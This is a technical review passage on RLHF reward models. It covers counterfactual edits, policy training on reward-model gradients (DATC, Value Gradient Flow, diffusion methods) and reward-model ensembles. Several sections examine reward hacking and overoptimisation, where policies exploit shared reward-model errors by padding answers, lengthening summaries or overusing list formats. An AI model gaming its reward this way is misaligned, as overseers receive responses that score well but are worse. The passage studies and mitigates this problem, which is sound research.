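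Some of CROME's gain also comes from the editor's knowledge. For a version of CROME that compares two answers directly, replacing Gemini as the editor with the weaker Gemma-3-27B cut the advantage over RRM from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge. That may be right, but neither baseline used any labels from Gemini, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of editing from the benefit of extra labels by a strong model.

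Checks on edit quality often rely on language models too. Two models gave RewardExplainer's edits average scores above 9 out of 10, but one of them had written the edits.

RATE, an earlier method that both teams cite, corrects for the editor's unrequested changes by rewriting twice. Suppose a list adds 0.3 points to a response's score and any rewrite by the editor adds 0.5 points of polish. If the editor removes the list from a response that scores 2.0, the score rises to 2.2, which makes the list look harmful. If the editor then puts the list back and adds no further polish, the score rises to 2.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.3, the correct effect of the list. Rules like DynaCF's avoid the problem but cover only the features that someone wrote a rule for.

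### When irrelevant features become relevant

Features such as tone and length matter for some prompts. A user may ask for a short answer or a numbered list, and a good forecast often includes an honest uncertainty range. A reward model that always ignores these features will misscore responses to such prompts. If a feature appears mostly in losing responses, as in RewardExplainer's debiasing data, training can even teach the model to penalize it. Fein and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection for length in newer reward models.

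RRM's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, which could mean that invariance removed something useful. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features affect mathematics and code less, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. When Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on UltraFeedback, reasoning accuracy rose from 91.2% to 94.4%, so the drop may depend on the dataset. None of these experiments isolates the effect of invariance. A direct test would train a reward model on invariance edits for length, then evaluate it on prompts that specify a length. The length corrections that Bu and colleagues examined failed a similar test. A safer invariance loss would apply only to prompts where the edited feature doesn't matter, but a person or model would have to identify those prompts.

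### Copying a teacher's gradients

A trained reward model can supply the derivatives that people cannot. For a 500-token response with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the gradient of the model's score with respect to those embeddings has about two million entries, while the score is one number. A smaller reward model could in principle be trained to match both the score and the gradient, as in Sobolev training. A limited literature search found no study that trains a language reward model this way, though one may exist.

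The closest work studies other kinds of model. In *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Li and Sun (2022) train a small language model to match a larger one's gradients as well as its outputs. They report better results than earlier distillation methods and that the two models behave more consistently. *CLIP-KD* (2023) includes a similar loss for models that match images with captions. Neither result shows that a reward model's gradients are accurate enough to be worth copying.

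Two language models usually have different embeddings, often with different numbers of dimensions, so their gradients are not directly comparable. If the models share a vocabulary, the student could instead match the teacher's estimates of g · (e′ − e) for a set of substitutions. Or the teacher could score each edited response, which takes one forward pass per edit but measures the full change in score and uses only text that a person could read and check.

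## Can the gradients of a text reward model be used to train a policy?

The standard policy update uses one number from the reward model for each response. A backward pass through the same model produces millions more, indicating which tokens raise or lower the score. Several methods from 2026 use these gradients to train or steer a language model. The best evidence so far is for the cautious approach of using the gradient only to weight each token in a finished response. Few experiments on text use the gradient to search for new responses, and experience with images suggests that moving far along the gradient is risky.

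### Where the path breaks

Training on the reward gradient requires a chain of derivatives from the score back to the policy's weights. The policy computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, sampling picks one token, and the reward model looks up that token's embedding. Each of these operations except sampling has a useful derivative. If a small change in the weights raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.50 to 0.51, the sampled token usually stays the same, and so does the score. Occasionally the token switches and the score jumps. The derivative of a sampled score is therefore zero almost everywhere, as in Suh and colleagues' step function, even though the average score changes smoothly.

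There are three common repairs:

- **Soft embeddings.** The reward model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average has a derivative, but reward models train only on real tokens, so their scores for such blends are unreliable.
- **The straight-through estimator.** The reward model receives the sampled token, but the backward pass treats the input as if it had been the blend. The score is now for real text, but the slope at the sampled token stands in for the slope at the blend.
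- **Continuous generation.** Some language models refine embeddings over many steps and convert them to tokens only at the end. This leaves a single break, after the last step, and a critic can bridge it by predicting the reward from the embeddings.

### Why uncertain positions are the hardest

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) defines a distance for each of the first two repairs. For soft embeddings, it is the distance from the blend to the nearest real embedding, and for the straight-through estimator, it is the distance from the sampled embedding to the blend. Both distances are zero when the policy is certain of the next token and tend to grow as its probabilities spread out.

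Suppose "Canberra" has the embedding (1, 0) and "Sydney" has (0.5, 1). If the policy gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, the weighted average of their embeddings is 0.11 from Canberra's embedding, and the sampled token's embedding is on average 0.20 from the weighted average. If each token has a probability of 0.5, both distances are 0.56.

Tejaswi and colleagues work with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. Early steps leave most of the text uncertain. Their method, EntRGi, gives the reward model a mixture of the two inputs,

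(1 − w) · blend + w · sampled embedding, with w = H / log K,

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position and K is the size of the vocabulary. The intention is to use blends where the model is confident and real tokens where it is not. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, however, w reaches one half only when the model is as uncertain as it would be among about 390 equally likely tokens. With ten equally likely tokens, w is 0.19 and the input is still mostly blend. At maximum entropy w is 1, which is the straight-through estimator with its full error.

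The EntRGi paper reports that its method steers 7-billion-parameter models better than APS, an earlier straight-through method. Training a model on its own steered responses also gave a 70% relative improvement over diffu-GRPO, which uses only reward scores.

The two distances are only a rough guide to the error in the gradient. In an example from the previous section, the score at a fraction t of the way from one token to another is 1 − 2t², so the first token scores 1 and the second scores −1. If the policy writes the first with probability p, its expected score is 2p − 1, which has slope 2 in p. Both repairs estimate this slope as 4(1 − p) on average. The estimate is exact at p = 0.5, even though the distances are large there, but at p = 0.9 it is 0.4, a fifth of the true slope. The error matters less as p approaches 1, because changing the logits then hardly changes the probabilities.

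### How DATC weights tokens

GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one an advantage, A = (r − average r) / σ, where σ is the spread of rewards in the group. Every token in a response gets the same A. If a good response contains one false claim, training reinforces the claim as strongly as the rest. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the reward gradient to distribute the advantage among the tokens. Their method, DATC, has five steps:

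1. **Find the reward gradient.** One backward pass through the frozen reward model gives the gradient f of the score with respect to the embedding at each position.
2. **Estimate the effect of every token.** For each token b with embedding W(b), the method computes v(b) = f · W(b). The difference v(b) − v(a) is the previous section's linear estimate for replacing token a with b.
3. **Map the gradient to the logits.** The straight-through estimator gives g(b) = p(b) · C(b) / σ, where C(b) is v(b) minus its average under the policy's probabilities p.
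4. **Compare it with the policy update.** Raising the log-probability of the sampled token a moves the logits in the direction k, with k(b) = 1 − p(b) for b = a and −p(b) for every other token. The credit d is the inner product of g and k.
5. **Set the weights.** In a response of T tokens, position t gets the weight

w(t) = T · exp(A · d(t) / τ) / sum over positions of exp(A · d / τ),

and its advantage becomes A · w(t). The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are.

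For example, suppose a policy with a vocabulary of three tokens has to complete "The capital of Australia is", it samples Canberra, and σ is 1. The average of v is 0.8.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Estimated effect v | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Centred effect C | 1.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Reward gradient g | 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| Update direction k | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

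The credit is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.44, so reinforcing Canberra should raise the reward. If the policy had sampled Sydney and the reward gradient were the same, k would be (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) and the credit would be −0.40.

For a response with three positions whose credits are 0.44, 0 and −0.40, the weights are 1.45, 0.93 and 0.62 when A = 1 and τ = 1. If the response is worse than average, with A = −1, the weights are 0.62, 0.96 and 1.43, so training suppresses the third token most. The weights always average 1 and are never negative, so a wrong gradient can give a token too much or too little weight, but it can't turn reinforcement into suppression.

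In the experiments, Hu and colleagues standardise the credits within each response, then raise τ until every weight is between 1/λ and λ, with λ = 4 in the main runs. In the example, standardising gives weights of 2.2, 0.6 and 0.19. The last is below 1/λ = 0.25, so τ rises to about 1.16 and the weights become 2.07, 0.68 and 0.25.

Credits are close to zero wherever the policy is confident. If Canberra had a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each, the same values of v would give a credit of 0.0015 instead of 0.44. DATC therefore makes its largest changes at uncertain positions, where the blend is furthest from any real token.

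### DATC's results

Hu and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores show how often a model's response beats a reference response, as a percentage of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. RM-Reward is the average score on held-out prompts from the reward model used to train the policy. The DATC figures are means over three training runs.

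| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC | RM-Reward, GRPO | RM-Reward, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.39 | 49.57 | 28.49 | 39.31 | 10.87 | 13.35 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.80 | 73.66 | 73.60 | 74.86 | 13.75 | 14.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.73 | 12.58 | 2.83 | 5.10 | 4.55 | 11.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.61 | 27.08 | 8.41 | 9.35 | 19.61 | 24.73 |

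DATC's gain on Qwen Base is large, but its AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard gains on Qwen Instruct are smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs. The tables give no spread for GRPO. A human evaluation used three runs of every method on Qwen Base, so the team evidently trained the baselines three times too, but it is unclear how much their scores varied.

RM-Reward is weak evidence of quality because both methods train to raise it, and DATC also uses the reward model's gradient. On Llama Base, RM-Reward rose by more than 7 points, while Arena-Hard rose by about 2. The human evaluation is more convincing. Seven people compared responses from four Qwen Base policies on 120 prompts, and DATC's response won on 78 of them, compared with 20 for GRPO. DATC's answers were shorter than GRPO's on both Base models, so longer answers don't explain the gains there.

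Experiments on Qwen Base also compared DATC with other ways of assigning credit. P2T uses the reward model's input gradient to estimate the effect of replacing each token, but omits DATC's comparison with the policy update. RED scores successive prefixes of the response and credits each token with the change in score.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | RM-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 10.87 |
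| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 10.96 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.14 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 13.35 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 32.62 | 26.99 | 10.73 |
| DATC, without the angle between g and k | 1.53 | 1.23 | −4.02 |

The shuffled version, which uses the same weights at the wrong positions, did worse than GRPO. Unequal weights therefore don't help by themselves, and the reward gradient must contain some correct information about which tokens matter. P2T also uses that gradient but was no better than GRPO overall, which suggests that the policy's own probabilities are an important part of the calculation. RED may have done poorly because it scores prefixes, while reward models usually train on complete responses. Hu and colleagues ran these baselines themselves, and the baselines might do better with other settings.

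The last row is harder to interpret. This version replaces the credit with the product of the lengths of g and k, which is never negative. k is longest when the policy samples an unlikely token. Such tokens tend to get extra reinforcement in good responses and less suppression in bad ones, so training may raise their probability whatever they are. If so, the collapse shows that badly chosen weights can ruin training even when they are kept between 0.25 and 4, but it doesn't measure how accurate DATC's directions are.

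The derivation assumes that the logits at each position can change independently, although they all depend on the same weights. To test this assumption, Hu and colleagues took single training steps on 100 batches and compared the gain predicted under the assumption with the gain predicted from the actual change in the weights. The correlation was 0.59, and DATC's predicted gain exceeded GRPO's in every batch. But both predictions use the same straight-through gradient, so the comparison does not test whether that gradient is correct.

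DATC added 5.7–9.1% to GPU time. It requires access to the reward model's weights, and the reward model must use the same tokenizer as the policy because each of the policy's probabilities has to match a row of the reward model's embedding table. DATC therefore can't use programs that check answers or AI judges that return only a verdict.

### Moving a response along the gradient

DATC never changes the text that it evaluates. Value Gradient Flow, from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, does. It draws a few samples from a reference model and moves each one towards higher predicted reward. With N samples u₁ to u_N, one step is

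uᵢ ← uᵢ + ε · average over j of K(uⱼ, uᵢ) · ∇R(uⱼ),

where ε is the step size and K is near 1 for samples that are close together and near 0 for distant ones. After a fixed number of steps, the method keeps the sample with the highest predicted reward. With zero steps, it reduces to best-of-n sampling. For text, the samples are continuous representations of whole responses, such as their token embeddings, and the method converts them back to tokens at the end.

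The number and size of the steps, rather than a KL penalty, limit how far a sample can move. If the slope of the reward has an upper limit, Xu and colleagues' bound on the squared distance between the old and new distributions grows in proportion to ε times the number of steps. The bound does not limit how wrong the reward model is where the samples end up.

The earlier example of a model that extrapolates a straight line shows why the number of steps matters. The true reward is 2a − a², the data stop at a = 0.8, and the model predicts a slope of 0.6 beyond that point. If a single sample starts at a = 0.8 and the step size is 0.2, each step adds 0.12 to a.

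| Steps | Action | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Two gradient steps improve the action even though the predicted slope is already too steep. Ten steps lose all of the reward, while the predicted reward keeps rising.

In their robot experiments, Xu and colleagues trained with one to five steps of size 0.05 to 0.2, and the best number of steps differed between tasks. They suggest taking no steps at test time if the value function extrapolates badly. On a task with two cubes to move, the method averaged 70% success, compared with 29% for the best baseline. In a giant maze, its success rate was 3%, compared with the best baseline's 26%.

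The text experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an older and fairly small model, with GPT-4 as the judge. On summaries of Reddit posts, responses from Value Gradient Flow beat the human-written references 68.1% of the time, compared with 61.2% for DPO, 58.3% for best-of-n sampling and 57.3% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset, Value Gradient Flow beat the preferred responses in the data 59.0% of the time, and DPO did so 51.5% of the time. PPO won 45.5%, slightly below the 46.2% of the model it started from, so it was probably a weak baseline. The paper gives no spread for these win rates. They are encouraging, but they don't show how quality changes as a response moves further from the starting text.

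### Image models and overoptimisation

A reward model's gradient can pass all the way back to the weights of a diffusion image generator. The generator turns noise into an image through a series of smooth steps, with no sampled tokens to block the gradient, and the reward model scores the pixels. Two papers from 2023 train image models this way. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, by Clark, Vicol and colleagues, introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, by Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, introduced AlignProp. Both methods raised the reward faster than reinforcement learning did.

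Both are also prone to overoptimisation. When Clark and colleagues trained for too long on a score for visual appeal, the images scored highly but became too similar to one another. This happened even though the gradient was an exact derivative of the learned score, so fixing the gradient path for text would not prevent the same failure. Some versions of DRaFT differentiate through only the last few steps, which saves memory and avoids multiplying derivatives over the whole chain.

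### A critic for continuous text

Continuous language models are closer to image generators. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained one with 105 million parameters on four kinds of puzzle. The model starts from noise, refines the embeddings of the whole answer over up to 64 steps, and then converts them to tokens. A program checks whether the answer is correct.

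Neither the program nor the conversion to tokens has a useful derivative, so the team trained a critic to predict from the unfinished embeddings whether the answer will be correct. Each policy update picks a step near the middle and follows the critic's gradient back through that one step. This avoids the product of derivatives that can explode over a long chain. The better of two critics makes a separate prediction at every token position. Accuracy is in per cent:

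| Training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
| Score-function update | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| Critic with one prediction per state | 47.4 | 64.1 | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| Critic with one prediction per position | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |

Han and colleagues also compared the two kinds of gradient on Game24 before any reinforcement learning. They split a set of sampled answers in half, averaged the gradients in each half and measured how well the averages agreed. The critic's gradients agreed with 256 or more answers, while the score-function gradients agreed no better than noise even with 2,048. The halves could agree because they shared the same error, such as one caused by a ripple in the critic. But one large step along the critic's gradient also raised accuracy on new puzzles by about 4 points,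 while a score-function step changed it by less than about 1 point.

The critic's gradient was reliable only while the critic kept learning. In the main method, the critic trains on newly checked answers after every policy update. With a fixed critic, Game24 accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic's predicted chance of success approached 100%. Its predictions had initially had a correlation of 0.93 with the outcomes. An RLHF reward model also normally stays fixed, and updating it this way would be much more expensive because people, rather than a program, would have to judge the new answers. Han and colleagues did not test learned rewards.

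GPT-2, an ordinary language model of similar size, reached 60.9% on Countdown and 92.8% on Knights and Knaves with score-function training. Continuous generation makes the reward gradient easier to use, but on these two tasks that advantage did not make up for the continuous model being weaker.

### Does GRPO already follow a value gradient?

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose that ordinary training already contains a signal like the gradient of a value function. They offer this as an explanation of why GRPO works well without a critic. (They describe PPO as critic-free too, although it normally trains a value model.)

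Asadulaev and colleagues start from a rollout in which every step is differentiable. Backpropagating through it gives the derivative of the later reward with respect to each state, and the average of this derivative is the value gradient. If each action is a mean plus noise from a fixed distribution, the score-function update has the same average as one that uses the reward's gradient. In text, sampling a token breaks the differentiable path, but attention still connects later positions to earlier ones. They argue that this connection carries most of the signal, and that the missing part is at most proportional to √(H / log K), which is small when the policy is confident.

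Several of these assumptions fail for an ordinary language model:

- **Tokens are not a mean plus noise.** There is no small shift that turns one token into another, so the equivalence between the two updates does not carry over.
- **GRPO does not use the reward's slope.** Like other policy-gradient methods, it needs only the score.
- **The missing part is the whole path.** A reward model sees only tokens, so the policy's hidden states can affect the reward only through the tokens it samples. When the policy is confident, the missing part is small, but so is the value gradient itself.
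- **The stated recursion has a zero in it.** The paper passes the signal between the final-layer states of neighbouring positions. By its own equation for a transformer, each final-layer state depends on the layer below, not on other final-layer states. With the tokens held fixed, the derivative between them is therefore zero. Signals do pass between positions in lower layers, so a revised recursion might avoid this particular problem.

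The hypothesis also predicts that reinforcement learning helps most when a model has both a strong value-gradient signal and room to improve. Asadulaev and colleagues tested this on 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B. The task was to copy a label from the prompt, and the reward was the probability of the correct label. Their score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the improvement from GRPO. Adding the model's initial reward to the score gave a correlation of 0.73 with its final reward.

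This may be a useful way to choose a checkpoint, but it only weakly supports the explanation. The reward was a smooth function of the logits for a single token, so the test left out the sampling gap that the theory has to address. The score also multiplies the gradient signal by the room for improvement, and the room for improvement could account for much of the correlation.

A simpler explanation is that the score-function gradient for tokens is accurate enough without a critic. Han and colleagues found some evidence for this with GPT-2 on Game24. In samples with at least 1,024 answers, the gradients from the two halves agreed more than they would by chance.

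## Do ensembles make reward models more reliable?

A policy trained against one reward model can exploit that model's errors. Combining the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) makes this harder, as long as the models make different mistakes. In experiments, ensembles usually beat single reward models and reduce overoptimisation. They do not reliably prevent it, because models trained on the same labels share many errors. Disagreement within an ensemble can also help identify which comparisons are worth labelling. The measured benefits are larger for this use, but they come from experiments with simulated annotators.

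### Three ways to combine scores

If K reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, the usual rules are:

mean: R = average of the scores

minimum: R = lowest score

variance penalty: R = average of the scores − λ · variance of the scores

The weight λ sets how heavily the rule penalises disagreement. The table applies the rules to three responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
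|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.97 | 1.8 | 1.96 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 2.57 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.97 | 3.8 | 3.96 |

The mean ranks B above A because B's two high scores outweigh its low one. The minimum ranks A higher, and so does the variance penalty for any λ above about 0.21. If model 3 is the one that is wrong, B is the better response and both cautious rules rank it lower.

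C is a padded answer that deserves a score of about 1, but all three models add 3 points for its length, so every rule ranks it first. Adding the same amount to each model's score for an answer raises the mean and the minimum by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so none of these rules can detect an error that all the models share.

The minimum and the variance penalty also need the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide. If model 2 subtracted 10 from all its scores for this prompt, every response would get its lowest score from model 2. The minimum would then always be model 2's score, which would rank B above A. The mean would still rank the responses as before. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the training loss. Scores of 103 and 101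 then move towards 1 and −1, which keeps the gap between them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, uses the same fix and warns that researchers often overlook it.

### Early results with a gold reward model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic case for ensembles in RLHF in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold reward model in place of annotators, and trained the proxy reward models on responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

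With best-of-n sampling, the abstract reports gains of up to 70% over single reward models. The main text gives about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, for reward models of 44 million parameters. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so the shape of the curves is better evidence. The gold score did not decline with the minimum or the variance penalty, even at n = 12,500, but it declined with the mean when the labels were noisy.

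Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without any notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, and the policy then improved much less. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point, but it still needed a KL penalty.

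The variance of the scores during PPO helps explain the result. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. One would expect this if the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The cautious rules also helped when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

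This design probably favours ensembles. The gold model's preferences are correct by definition and the flipped labels are random, so many of the proxies' errors come from noise and limited data. Real annotators also have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and every model trained on their labels can learn these biases.

### Models with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks, and their results were less favourable. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out data, the 25 models in each group were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

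The reward models agreed much less about responses selected for a high reward. When picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining chose different ones more than half the time. When one model picked the best of several responses, models with the same pretraining scored that response higher than models with different pretraining did. Similar accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that two reward models will train similar policies.

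Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best overall. On summaries of Reddit posts, responses selected by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better than single models when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels. On dialogue, however, PaLM 2's judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble under best-of-n sampling.

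The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was worse overall, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. But the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Coste and colleagues' main models were even smaller, and a quarter of their labels were wrong in the noisy condition. The cautious rules may help mainly when the individual models are poor.

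Some errors persisted with both kinds of ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses used a certain list format, so the labels gave little reason to reward it. After RLHF, the share rose to about 50% for policies trained on three of the five individual reward models, and for the policy trained on the ensemble's mean. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The team ran this analysis only with the mean. A stricter rule for combining scores might have limited the lists, because not every member encouraged them to the same extent.

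A simple model of the errors shows why diversity matters more than numbers. Suppose each reward model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of K models then has error variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, averaging five models reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.84σ². Using ten models reduces it only to 0.82σ², while lowering ρ to 0.6 with five models reduces it to 0.68σ². The models' disagreement, measured by the sample variance of their scores, averages only (1 − ρ)σ², so at ρ = 0.8 it leaves out four fifths of each model's error variance.

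### Why separately trained models make the same mistake

In the toy dataset from the first section, the labels determine only that the weights on points and length sum to 1. Gradient descent leaves the difference between the two weights at its initial value, D. After training, a model scores the tight answer above the padded one by 3D − 1.

Three models that start with D = 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3 give gaps of 1.4, −0.7 and −1.9. They rank the answers differently, which correctly shows that the labels did not determine which answer is better. If they start with D = 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01, the gaps are −0.94, −0.91 and −1.03, so all three score the padded answer higher by nearly the same amount. The labels are just as ambiguous as before, but the ensemble no longer shows it because the models started out too similar.

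Real reward models start from pretrained networks, so they already share many features. Eisenstein and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. As a policy trains, its responses can move far from the data the reward models were trained on.

One remedy is to build permanent differences into the ensemble's members. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) adds a fixed random network to each member. The trainable part learns to compensate for the random part where there are labels, but the members still differ elsewhere. In the toy dataset, this would be like giving each model its own large D. However, the random networks read the features of a shared language model, so they can't create disagreement about anything those features leave out.

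### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining five language models to get one ensemble is impractical at current sizes. Developers could start from different publicly available models instead, although those models may share much of their pretraining text. Most designs that need less computation give up some diversity.

| Design | What differs between members | Full network passes to score a response | Measures disagreement |
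|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, different pretraining | All weights | K | Yes |
| Separate models, same pretraining | Fine-tuned weights | K | Yes |
| Low-rank adapters | Small additions to each layer | K | Yes |
| Several heads | Final scoring layers | 1 | Yes |
| Weight averaging | Nothing after averaging | 1 | No |

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, PPO reached about the same gold score with this multi-head model as with three separate reward models, and both did better than a single model. The multi-head model needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model needed three. They chose three members because they read Coste and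 colleagues as finding no gain from more, but that paper reports a noticeable gain from a fourth, so the ensemble of separate models may have been weaker than it could have been.

Linear heads on a shared network can differ only in how they weight that network's features. If a padded answer and a good one produce nearly the same final state, each head gives the two answers nearly the same score. Low-rank adapters, which add small trainable matrices to the layers of a frozen network, let the ensemble's members develop different features. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

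WARM, proposed by Ramé and colleagues in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into a single model, so scoring takes no more compute than with one model. But *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging loses information about uncertainty. Averaging also works best with models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because the same weight can have unrelated functions in networks trained separately. That rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

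A Bayesian linear head estimates uncertainty without training several models. Let d be the difference between two responses' features. If H is the identity matrix plus the sum of ddᵀ over the training pairs, the uncertainty in the score gap is √(dᵀH⁻¹d). In the toy dataset, the training pairs differ by (2, 2), (1, 1) and (3, 3) in points and length. The uncertainty is 0.53 for another pair that differs by (2, 2), and 4.25 for the tight and padded answers, which differ by (2, −4). It is high for the comparison that the labels could not settle, even though a set of similar models would have agreed on it. Like the other heads, this one depends on the network representing points and length separately.

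### How large should the penalty be?

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary that can shift the distribution of scores towards lower rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst expected reward, including the adversary's payment, is

R = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)).

R approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, R equals the variance-penalized score with λ = 1/(2β). For response B and β = 1, the formula gives 1.24, close to the 1.15 in the table.

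Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of the usual KL penalty, which would remove the need to tune λ. At the values used in practice, this makes the variance penalty too large. With Coste and colleagues' KL penalty of 0.01, λ would be 50, whereas their PPO analysis used a λ of 0.1. Response B would then score about −140, although no model scored it below 0.2. The exact formula gives 0.21, which is close to the minimum. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the variance penalty is too pessimistic when β is small and that the two coefficients need not be equal, but they still recommend setting them equal by default for small ensembles. The paper has no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that this works better than tuning λ.

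Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of the variance estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% with five models. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 models. A hundred heads on one network are practical to train and reduce the error to 14%, but they measure only the uncertainty that arises after the shared layers.

### Is the measured uncertainty accurate?

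When a calibrated reward model predicts an 80% preference, annotators agree about 80% of the time. *RewardUQ* tested calibration and accuracy for small neural-network heads, low-rank adapters, Bayesian linear heads and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble. It used models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training datasets.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but not all. The choice of starting model mattered more. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. This is useful if such a model is available, but it does not reduce the total number of labels used. The smaller models also tended to be slightly overconfident in their high-confidence predictions.

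These tests used the fixed responses in RewardBench and did not train any policies. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that performed similarly on held-out data diverged on optimised responses, so a model that is well calibrated on a benchmark may not stay so during RLHF. Starting every ensemble member from the same tuned reward model could also make shared errors more likely, and *RewardUQ*'s measures would not necessarily reveal them.

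*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses reward uncertainty to reweight the advantages in GRPO. It estimates this uncertainty with conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so two responses that score 2.0 and 2.1 get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 10. A tiny difference due to noise can therefore have a large effect. The paper reports better calibration, less reward hacking and better policies than standard GRPO on three datasets. However, the usual guarantee of conformal prediction requires new responses to resemble the held-out ones, and policy training changes the responses.

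### Choosing which pairs to label

Disagreement among the models is useful even when it's unclear which one is right, because an annotator can decide which response is better. Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.13 that response B will beat response A. A label for this pair will contradict at least one of them. If all three had predicted 0.88, the label would probably add little information.

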